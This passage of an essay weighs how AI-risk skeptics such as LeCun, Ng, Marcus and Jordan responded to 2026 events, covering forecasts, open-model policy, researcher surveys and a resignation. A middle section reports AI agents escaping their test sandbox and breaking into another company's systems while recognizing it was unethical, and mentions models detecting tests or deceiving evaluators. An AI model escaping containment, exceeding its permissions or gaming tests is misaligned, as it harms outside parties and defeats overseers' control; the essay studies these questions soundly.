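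LeCun grants more of the argument for existential risk than Ng does. In his 2026 conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he said there was "no question in my mind" that machines would one day match humans in every domain (LeCun and Manyika). He has agreed since 2019 that people must be able to correct a machine's objectives. He also accepts that some people will misuse AI, but he told TIME in 2023 that the printing press had helped people spread misinformation too, and that such technologies bring enough benefits that "you might want to live with those risks". He is much more afraid that a handful of American and Chinese companies will control AI, which he wrote in October 2023 "is what keeps me up at night", according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*.

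Marcus shares most of Hinton's worries. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he warned about fake images and text, bad actors, and machines that learn unexpected behavior. "I agree with every word," Marcus wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*. He had just called for a neutral, nonprofit International Agency for AI.

Jordan's main concession is about power. *How AI Fails Us*, a 2021 paper he co-wrote with Siddarth, Acemoglu and others, argues that the pursuit of autonomous machines that outperform people tends to concentrate power in "an engineering elite".

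The table adds concessions from the earlier debates. A dash means only that the person's statements in these debates don't clearly address the risk.

| | Misuse | Concentrated power | Present harms | AI that people can't control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | Bioweapons deserve more study (2023); hacking is "a legitimate risk" (2026) | A real risk (2023) | Bias, errors and lost jobs (2023) | Under a 0.1% chance that a leading system sets out to destroy humanity within 100 years (2023) |
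| LeCun | Some misuse, which the benefits outweigh (2023) | A "catastrophe" (2023) | Lost jobs and AI weapons, which he expected (2019) | Superhuman machines will come, and engineers must design their objectives and guardrails well (2019 to 2026) |
| Melanie Mitchell | The only plausible scenario her opponents had, though she doubted it (2023) | — | Harms such as bias and misinformation, from which extinction talk distracts (2023) | — |
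| Marcus | Bad actors will use AI (2023) | Talk of doom has made the leading companies more powerful (2026) | Misinformation (2023) | Machines learn unexpected behavior and are hard to control (2023) |
| Jordan | — | An "engineering elite" gains too much (2021) | — | — |

The skeptics concede least in the last column, which the takeover argument depends on. LeCun does accept that superhuman machines will come and that somebody has to design them carefully, but he also told Manyika that even if AI systems become better than people at research, "we will still be their boss." Bengio and Hinton doubt that, so agreeing with them about how capable the machines will be doesn't bring LeCun much closer to their position.

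### Old positions and new ones

Most of these researchers never disagreed with the points they concede, so their concessions aren't evidence that they changed their minds. LeCun said in 2023 that he had "no doubt" superhuman AI would exist, so his 2026 remark to Manyika was nothing new. Since his Senate testimony in May 2023, Marcus has asked for AI models to be tested before release.

Ng's acceptance of the hacking risk comes closest to a change of position, but he was already taking deliberate misuse seriously in December 2023. He responded to Mythos as a concrete case of dangerous capability without changing his mind about extinction.

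Ng now sounds less worried about jobs. In 2023 he said he was more concerned about job displacement than Marc Andreessen was. In May 2026 he opened *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market* with "There will be no AI jobpocalypse", and cited strong hiring of software engineers and a US unemployment rate of 4.3%. The two statements are compatible, since many people can lose their jobs while others find new ones, and a low overall unemployment rate can hide job losses in particular occupations. Still, anyone hoping to build an argument on Ng's worry about jobs had less to work with in 2026 than in 2023.

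### The missing quadrant

Some researchers expect rapid progress in AI but don't accept the usual argument about superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit research group, STABL, to develop this position. They sort views by whether a person takes seriously both AI's power to transform society and the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organizations need to change.

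Kapoor and colleagues argue that many AI chief executives take only AI's power seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. They put some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same group, because those critics rely mainly on slowing AI down. They think other people take only the bottlenecks seriously and try to protect existing institutions from change, and that far too few people take both seriously.

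Their example is medicine, where an AI might find promising drugs very quickly but clinical trials take years. An enthusiast predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, while a defender of the status quo only points to the trials. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether drug testing could become faster, for instance by doing some of it in computer simulations.

They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, the process behind the "intelligence explosion" in some versions of the takeover argument. Most measures of progress toward this use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has improved rapidly on those. They see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by AI agents. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, so they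 have named a result that could change their minds, which few people in this dispute have done.

Their emphasis on bottlenecks is a good reason to expect AI to transform hospitals or law firms slowly. It is less reassuring about attacks, because a criminal can use AI against a hospital immediately, even if the hospital needs years to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues argue for resilience, so that society can withstand harmful uses of AI. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think aligning the models or restricting access to them will be enough.

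This position is close to what two of them wrote earlier. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI was a "normal" technology, but they gave electricity and the internet as examples of normal technologies and said explicitly that they didn't mean to understate AI's impact (Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*).

### The same fear, opposite policies

LeCun told Tegmark in October 2023 that they would both consider it "a catastrophe" if a few companies controlled AI (Business Insider). Bengio, at least, did share this fear. If the companies kept that control forever and used it badly, the result could count as an existential catastrophe in the broad sense, even if no AI went rogue. But the same fear leads LeCun to favor open-weight models and Bengio to favor closed ones under outside supervision.

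LeCun, who defends openness, signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, as did Ng and Narayanan. The signatories concede that "malicious actors" can abuse open models, but argue that people can abuse closed models too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer.

Some invented numbers show how people with the same two fears can end up with opposite policies. Suppose that lasting control by a few companies and a deadly attack using AI would be equally bad. Without an open release, the chances are 10% for lasting control and 1% for an attack. The options then look like this:

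| | Lasting control by a few companies | Deadly attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model closed | 10% | 1% | 11 |
| Release it, if this helps attackers a little | 6% | 2% | 8 |
| Release it, if this helps attackers a lot | 6% | 8% | 14 |

Whether a person should favor release depends on how much they think it helps attackers and how bad they think an attack could be. If an attack would be ten times as bad as lasting control, keeping the model closed scores 10 + 10 × 1 = 20 and releasing it scores 6 + 10 × 2 = 26, so release is the worse choice even if it helps attackers only a little. LeCun recognized this when he told TIME that for people who believe the risks are existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off".

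So the dispute over open models depends partly on the risk of extinction, but also on the more ordinary question of how much these models help attackers. LeCun argued in 2023 that open models had been available for several years without being used on a massive scale for cyberattacks or designing pathogens. That was reasonable evidence about the models of the time, but it is weak evidence about a model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos.

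Events in 2026 strengthened his case about power. On June 12 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later. The government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Ng opposed the export controls. LeCun repeated his comparison with the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" (TechCentral.ie, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026). Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* similarly argues that governments can use such restrictions as political leverage and that other countries may turn to Chinese AI in response.

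The episode showed that people who depend on a closed model can lose it overnight, which is a drawback of being able to cut off a hacker. LeCun did tell Manyika that, for safety reasons, researchers "could raise the threshold" for publishing work, although he warned that secrecy would slow them down. His remark was about research rather than model weights, but it is a small step toward asking what is too dangerous to share.

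The companies don't divide as neatly as LeCun's theory of regulatory capture suggests. In July 2026 Microsoft led an open letter defending open-weight models, which 235 companies signed (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed although they sell mostly closed models, while Anthropic did not (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). In 2023 LeCun had accused the heads of all three of trying to regulate their competitors away. Signing a letter commits a company to little, but OpenAI's and Google's signatures make a joint campaign against open models less likely.

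### Measures that both sides have backed

Bengio signed the March 2023 pause letter (Fortune, 2023), and Marcus endorsed it despite doubts about the details. Marcus could support the pause without expecting AI to kill everyone because he wanted time for research that would make AI trustworthy and reliable, which he thought existing methods weren't doing.

Testing models before release is a more durable example. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, proposed that companies voluntarily give a standards body access to new models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them to enter the US market. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Marcus wrote, "I am genuinely excited." In June Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who also signed the statement, had gone further by arguing for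 mandatory tests and audits, and for government power to block a model that posed unacceptable risks (Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026)).

Ng has accepted a weaker version. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with AI developers before they release their most advanced models widely (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). Ng called the order "a reasonable compromise". Marcus wrote in *When dreams for AI sanity come true* that it was "thrilling to see a dream come true". The two usually disagree about regulation, and they liked different things about the order. Ng approved of its voluntary framework, whereas Marcus soon complained that the testing wasn't mandatory, independent or transparent enough. They would probably disagree about Hassabis's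 tests once those became compulsory.

Ng argues against compulsion on the grounds that governments overreact to small risks. Many US states require hundreds of hours of training before someone can braid hair for money, and he would prefer no rules to these. He is probably right about hair, where the worst outcome is lice or an infection. But few people would want unlicensed surgeons, so the example supports his argument only if AI's risks are more like those of braiding than surgery.

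Ng's own account of hacking offers a better basis for agreement. He expects tools like Mythos to favor defenders eventually, because defenders can use them to find and fix their own flaws, but he worries about the period before those fixes are made. A hospital that needs three months to repair its software is safer if it gets the tool three months before attackers do. This seems to be a reason to delay the open release of such a model, though Ng doesn't draw that conclusion. The model would still be released openly in the end, as LeCun wants.

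It is harder to find a specific measure that LeCun has backed together with the worried researchers. He did agree to the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 list of aims for AI research, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes, and so did Stuart Russell. One principle calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. LeCun could sign this sincerely and do very little, because he thinks the expected impact is tiny. Reporting serious incidents ought to suit him better, since he wants engineers to find and fix faults, but he doesn't appear to have joined Bengio or Hinton in supporting a particular law that requires it.

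Appealing to shared concerns can also make a skeptic suspicious. Ng cites a large British study that tested alarming messages about AI on the public and found that extinction was largely unpersuasive, while warfare and the environment worked better. He expects campaigners to switch to whichever messages work. He wrote that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but that when someone argues against AI he considers whether their position is consistent. A worried researcher who talked to him only about hacking, hoping to bring up extinction later, might confirm his suspicion. It would be safer to admit the disagreement and propose a test that is useful whichever side is right.

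Ng and Hinton would both want to test whether a model can break into a hospital's network, Ng because criminals could use the model to do it and Hinton because a rogue AI could use the same skill. They would still have to agree in advance on what result should delay a release, and they would need to prevent cheating. A reader of Marcus's post pointed out that companies could train models to recognize the test and behave well during it, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to cheat on emissions tests. Bengio worries about models that are themselves deceptive. Both problems require tests that the model can't tell apart from ordinary use.

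## How the skeptics responded to the AI of 2025 and 2026

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds when they saw what new AI models could do, years after they first heard the arguments. AI has since produced much bigger surprises. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Agents also escaped the test environments of several AI companies. If events like these can persuade people when arguments can't, the skeptics' statements should have changed.

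An event may bear on some skeptics' doubts but not others'. LeCun already expects superhuman machines, so an agent breaking out of its test environment is a better test of his view than an AI producing a brilliant proof.

### The forecast record

Some of the skeptics' forecasts are specific enough to check, and most of those are LeCun's.

| Who and when | Forecast | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
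| LeCun, January 2022 | However large it gets, a model trained on text will never learn that pushing a table also moves the things on it | Wrong: chatbots could answer such questions by 2023 |
| Marcus, May 2022 | In 2029, AI won't manage three of these five: follow a film, understand a novel, cook in any kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, turn published proofs into a form computers can check | Open: the coding and mathematics look much easier than they did, the cooking doesn't |
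| Ng, April 2023 | For decades at least, it will be implausible that an AI could outsmart billions of people who don't want it to harm them | Open |
| LeCun, June 2023 | Chatbots will disappear within five years | Due in 2028, with no sign of it yet |
| LeCun, 2024 | Language models are likely to fail at long answers, because their errors add up | Wrong where the model can check its work |
| LeCun, 2024 | Text alone won't teach a machine the physical skills that a teenager picks up in hours | Held so far |
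| LeCun, January 2025 | Within five years, nobody sensible will use a language model as the central part of an AI system | Due in January 2030 |
| LeCun, May 2026 | Today's methods won't reach human-level AI "for quite a while" | Open, and it has no date |

The clearest failed prediction is the one LeCun made to Lex Fridman about objects on a table. He said no text explains what happens to them when the table is pushed, so even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn it. He could reply that a model can answer a question about a table without knowing how tables behave, but that is a weaker claim than the one he made.

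His forecast about physical skills has done much better. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, he pointed out that nobody has built a "Level 5" car, which could drive itself anywhere a person could, or a robot that does jobs without being trained for them, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆* on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026). Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but only in areas their makers have prepared for. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reported that he also said language models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions.

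The forecasts that language models will be replaced are harder to judge. Between 2023 and 2025, LeCun moved his deadline from 2028 to 2030. He also weakened the prediction from language models "disappearing" to something closer to their no longer being the main component. A language model with enough search and memory attached could satisfy the newer version, even if everyone else saw it as a better chatbot.

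LeCun's forecast about long answers failed. In November 2026 an AI model helped produce a mathematical proof of 17.4 million lines. If each line has ten tokens and the model makes only one mistake per million tokens, LeCun's formula, (1 − e)ⁿ, gives less than a 1 in 10⁷⁵ chance of a correct proof, yet the proof is correct. A program that checks proofs rejects a bad step, and the model can try again, so errors don't accumulate. LeCun's argument may still have some force where nothing can check the model's work.

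### The Riemann hypothesis

The long proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. He published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and by the next day independent mathematicians had successfully run several checkers on it, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

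Hardly anyone expected the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so the skeptics weren't unusually bad at predicting it. Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone at a dinner the night before asked him whether such a proof was still several years off. He told them not to be sure, and woke up to news of one. In a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky noted that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

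LeCun's timing was particularly unlucky, though. On May 4 he said that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*. That month AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September and solutions to hundreds more open questions in October.

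By his October visit to Seoul, LeCun was making an exception for mathematics and software development. He said that current AI otherwise only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, according to Park (박, 2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He may have thought so in May too, since both reports are short and may leave things out. But he made the exception more than a month before the Riemann proof, so the proof doesn't refute what he said in Seoul.

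It is a very large exception, because AI is software. Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the proof should work for anything with a definite test, including "make AI better at making AI". That would speed up step 1 of the takeover argument even if robots still couldn't clear a table. He is right about the parts of AI research that a computer can score, such as making a program run faster. Choosing which idea to pursue is harder to score, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote for Kapoor and colleagues.

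Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant human-level AI had arrived. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI couldn't have produced the proof alone, because a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months. He adds that the proof would fill 250,000 pages and has so far taught nobody anything general about mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede similarly object that a proof ought to give people understanding.

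Marcus's point about guidance is a good answer to anyone who thinks the machine did everything. It is less reassuring about misuse, which by definition involves a person guiding the AI. The complaint about understanding concerns the purpose of mathematics, and someone worried about control won't be reassured to hear that an AI reaches correct results by a route no human can follow.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

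In the spring of 2026 Ng thought the argument about extinction was nearly over. "Fortunately our community beat it back," he wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. The argument revived that September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His post eventually reached 150 million views.

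Coxon's central claim was that people inside the companies believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Marcus thought Coxon was a good witness on that. He defended Coxon against false stories about his career and politics, and pointed out that he had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI. But Marcus doubted that people at these companies know much about the world outside their specialty, including how wars work. He had read the best-known attempt to explain how an AI would kill everyone, in a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and found that part of the book unconvincing.

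The distinction between belief and evidence is sound. The fear of many insiders is evidence for outsiders only if the insiders know something outsiders don't. They do see unreleased models, but Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic team leader who backed Coxon, said the risk from current models was low, according to TechSpot. He was worried about AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. Marcus and Hubinger agree that nobody has solved the alignment of superintelligence, and Marcus counts this against the people who have spent years and a great deal of money on it.

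If humanity is still here at the end of 2030, that will give Marcus hardly any evidence against Hubinger, because both men expect it. If Hubinger's ten-year estimate of over 10% were exactly 10% and spread evenly over the decade, the chance that humanity is gone by the end of 2030 would be about 4%, and it would be lower if the danger grows as AI improves.

Jordan was harsher about Coxon. He told Libération that many of the young people who have these discussions in Silicon Valley are naive, don't do engineering work and come from fields such as philosophy. He said that when they resign, they get to feel virtuous and already have their stock options (Cerf). This description doesn't fit Coxon well, since he spent two years on a technical team. It also doesn't fit the more than 1,100 AI company employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist, who asked the US government in July to support tools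 for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026).

The skeptics don't agree about why the companies' people say such things:

- Ng told Bloomberg TV that the industry was stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation, as it had earlier in the boom. But Constantin writes that The Next Web's own reporting on the wave of resignation posts found imitation, not coordination.
- Jordan thinks the companies want an excuse ready for when they are publicly traded, so that they can tell shareholders they missed a target because they were saving humanity.
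- LeCun called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "completely deluded" (Forlini).
- Marcus thinks that people in at least some of the companies mean it, and finds it terrifying that they carry on anyway.

LeCun's explanation undercuts Ng's. If the warnings are terrible for business, a company has less reason to fake them.

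### One incident, two readings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. *Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, 2026) reports that investigators found the agents had worked together as a "collective". People who already feared a loss of control saw this as a small example of it, because the agents had broken through a barrier that people had put between them and their goal.

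LeCun said he had "zero concerns" and called the incident with OpenAI's agents "totally preventable", because the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". Jordan blamed "bad engineering practices" and said OpenAI had let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them to. He said chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get.

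Ng's newsletter devoted part of its issue *Halloween 2026* (2026) to the year's runaway agents. It reported that the agents were trying to pass a test, not plotting against anybody. OpenAI had software that would have flagged the break-in more than a day ahead but wasn't using it on those tests. The newsletter concluded that the solution was better engineering and safety practices, not a pause.

But according to the same article, the agents that broke in recognized that this was out of bounds and unethical, and "forged ahead anyway". This is awkward for Ng, whose reassurance in 2023 relied on AI's understanding of what people want. Breaking into a company is a much smaller wrong than an existential catastrophe, but the agents' understanding didn't stop them. Someone trying to persuade Ng in 2023 would have needed a case like this.

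If bad engineering explains the incident, as LeCun says, it is harder to rely on engineers to prevent the next one. In 2019 he trusted the designers of superintelligent machines not to leave out safeguards. Today's agents aren't superintelligent, but one of the richest and most experienced AI companies in the world still left out basic ones. LeCun's account also matches the problem Russell illustrated with his coffee robot, a machine that does exactly what it was asked to do, with bad results.

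His best reply is that engineers learn from accidents, which is how he has always expected AI to become safe. This accident did lead Anthropic to cut its internal tests off from the live internet until it could rely on its monitoring, and OpenAI did the same for its riskier research environments.

An OpenAI safety researcher gave almost the same diagnosis as LeCun, that the companies are bad at computer security, but considered this one of the main reasons AI may do "great harm to the world". Bad engineering and danger are therefore largely compatible explanations of the July incident. LeCun and the researcher disagree about what will happen when the engineering improves.

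### An observation that would tell them apart

The number of escapes depends on how often agents try to get out and how often the sandbox fails to stop them. If agents try in 5% of 1,000 test runs and one attempt in ten succeeds, there are five escapes. LeCun has in mind a better sandbox, one that might let only one attempt in a thousand succeed, which would mean one escape in 20,000 runs. But agents would still try 50 times in every 1,000 runs, and a more capable model might escape the new sandbox as often as the old model escaped the old one.

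So an investigator would have to count the attempts as well as the escapes. OpenAI attributed the agents' behavior to training that had reinforced cheating, tasks they could not finish, and agents picking up goals from one another. The investigator could build an isolated copy of a network with a deliberate security flaw, remove those causes one at a time, and repeat the test on each new generation of models. If LeCun and Jordan are right, attempts should fall almost to zero once the causes are gone and stay there as the models improve. If the worried researchers are right, the attempts should persist, or the agents should get better at hiding them.

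The evidence from the 2026 incidents is only suggestive. Agents at Anthropic, Google and Meta also went beyond what their developers intended, so OpenAI's sloppiness can't be the only cause. But Google said that when its agents got into other companies' systems, they stopped each time before finishing, which may mean that training makes a difference.

A model could still spoil the experiment by recognizing that it was being tested. Neither side appears to have agreed to accept such a result, either. LeCun hasn't said what rate of attempts would concern him. Hubinger already considers current models low-risk, so a good result for them wouldn't reassure him about superintelligence.

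### Who changed what

LeCun hasn't changed his conclusion. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In Seoul he said that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity. He also said that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and take over. He added that developing AI with proper standards is safer than building jets (Park).

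His view of language models has shifted a little, apart from the exception for mathematics and software. As recently as February 2026 he had called them unsafe, but in Seoul he stressed that developers can adjust them not to give dangerous answers. These statements are compatible, because a model can give safe answers in conversation and still be unsafe as an agent. But after the July incident he could have said that he had warned everyone about building agents out of language models, and in the Fortune interview he blamed the sandboxes instead.

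Ng's position on extinction also hasn't changed since 2023, although his tone has varied. His 2023 Halloween letter, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, attacked the extinction argument. His 2026 letter doesn't mention extinction. In it he repeats that people spread fear to get publicity and influence politicians, but he also writes that "AI's potency means our community has real problems to solve". Six weeks earlier he had said on television that the warnings were science fiction, so the milder letter probably doesn't mean he has changed his mind.

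Jordan conceded only that Bengio is "a little different" from Hinton, because Bengio does practical work on safety. Marcus praised the Riemann proof but still believed that machines won't try to take over any time soon.

The people who changed their public positions the most were already worried about AI. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the days after Coxon's post, the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in development. Jordan dismissed the calls to slow down as "theater."

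## Surveys and interviews: how common the skeptics' views are among researchers

Only a handful of the skeptics are famous, but some of them think many other researchers agree with them. In October 2023 LeCun appealed to a "silent majority" of AI scientists who trusted the technology. Christopher Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had made a similar claim that spring. According to Ng's summary in *Existential Risk?*, Manning thought a "large, quiet majority" of the field was busy building useful software, didn't share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd" and believed the risks could be mitigated.

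Manning's claim covers what researchers pay attention to, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and, by implication, what they want done about it. He is right about attention, but the evidence on the other two is much less favorable to him.

### What researchers worry about most

The best evidence for Manning's view is a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). It ran in the summer of 2024, before the arrival of models trained to reason at length. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal and only 9% thought the risks were greater.

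The UCL team also asked, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes sorting 3,718 answers by hand. Some of the results were:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
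| Nothing | 1.4% |

More researchers named hype than existential risk. Even combined, the answers about existential risk, alignment, advanced AI in general, loss of human agency and unspecified safety fears total at most 12%.

But the question was about what worried people most, and someone who named another worry could still take existential risk seriously. Karanam concludes that most researchers aren't preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios, which seems right, but the answers don't show how many think such a scenario is impossible.

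*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The skeptics LeCun and Ng, by contrast, opposed even a six-month pause. But a researcher could want a slowdown because of jobs or hacking, so the survey doesn't show how many expect extinction.

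More than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed the July 2026 appeal for tools to pace AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Support for the appeal therefore extends beyond a few outspoken employees, but a petition counts only the people who agree with it, so it can't show whether they are a majority.

Researchers' views may depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading companies, who see unreleased models but also have more reason to believe in their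 employers' plans. The most common concerns were concentrated power and rapid, secret progress, and LeCun shares the concern about power.

### The 5% median

The best-known figure for researchers' views on extinction comes from an older survey, which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in October 2023. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of about 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The results are still a standard benchmark. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared them with the answers of 241 language models. But the survey predates most of the progress that might have changed researchers' minds.

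Nearly everyone answered a question about "extremely bad" outcomes and one of three questions about extinction, which AI Impacts assigned at random:

| What the question asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| The long-run effect of advanced AI being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
| AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% |
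| AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 5% |

The 10% estimate for extinction through loss of control is higher than the estimate for extinction from AI by any route, which can't be right, because loss of control is only one of those routes. Different people answered each version of the question, so nobody had to contradict themselves, but the wording evidently affected the numbers.

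Question framing affected forecasts of AI progress even more. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

Some critics suspect that people write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. In one forecasting experiment, people who first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant one in a million would naturally write 0% or 1%. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why the examples lowered people's estimates so much.

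The questions also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts admits it can't tell how much of the 5% is for extinction. This matters when comparing the answers with Ng's estimate of under one in ten million, which was for AI killing everyone. A researcher could agree with Ng and still answer 5% because they think humans might survive but lose control of their future.

Survey results also depend heavily on how severe an outcome the question asks about. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changes. Its examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of over $100 billion, which humanity could easily survive, so this result is not necessarily more alarming than a 5% chance of extinction.

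### Why the median hides the disagreement

The median is the middle answer, so it says little about how far apart people are. Imagine ten researchers who give these probabilities:

0%, 0%, 0%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 80%

The median is 5%, but the mean is 16.1%, and four of the ten researchers say at least 10%. If the most worried researcher raised their estimate from 80% to 100%, the median wouldn't change.

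In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance across four questions about such outcomes. In the 2022 survey, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome and 25% gave 0%, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

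About a quarter of those respondents were as dismissive as LeCun, and some who wrote 1% might agree with him too. Nearly half gave at least 10%, the bottom of Hinton's range. If the samples are representative, neither man holds the majority view, and LeCun's near-certainty is probably less common than serious worry. Someone who says 5% is far from thinking there is nothing to worry about, though Manning could rightly reply that a person who says 5% and goes back to building software isn't part of the "AI Safety crowd".

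### The people who didn't reply

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't take part. If their views differ from the respondents' views, the results suffer from nonresponse bias, which a large sample doesn't remove. Suppose half of the 2,778 respondents put the risk at 5% or more. That is about 1,400 people, or 7% of the 20,000 contacted. The true share among all 20,000 could then be anywhere from 7%, if none of the nonrespondents agreed with them, to 93%, if all of them did.

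Neither extreme is believable, but a modest bias could still distort the result. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply, and they made up half of the respondents, only a third of the whole group would be worried.

At least one prominent critic, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to answer, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat.

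AI Impacts has good evidence that its survey did not disproportionately attract alarmed researchers. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part because they feared extinction.

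That makes the 5% look less like the work of activists, but also less like a considered judgment, since someone who can't remember thinking about a subject may just pick a small round number. AI Impacts calls the answers rough guesses, useful mainly for refuting the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

The evidence supporting Manning has the same problem, probably to a greater degree. AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4% and notes that the UCL team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts is criticizing a rival, but a lower response rate does leave more room for bias.

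Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. In one extreme case, the organizers of a public event at Harvard University about existential risk from AI asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began, and the median answer was about 50%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on this subject, and the question was slightly different, so the figure is not evidence of what researchers in general think.

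### What people object to in conversation

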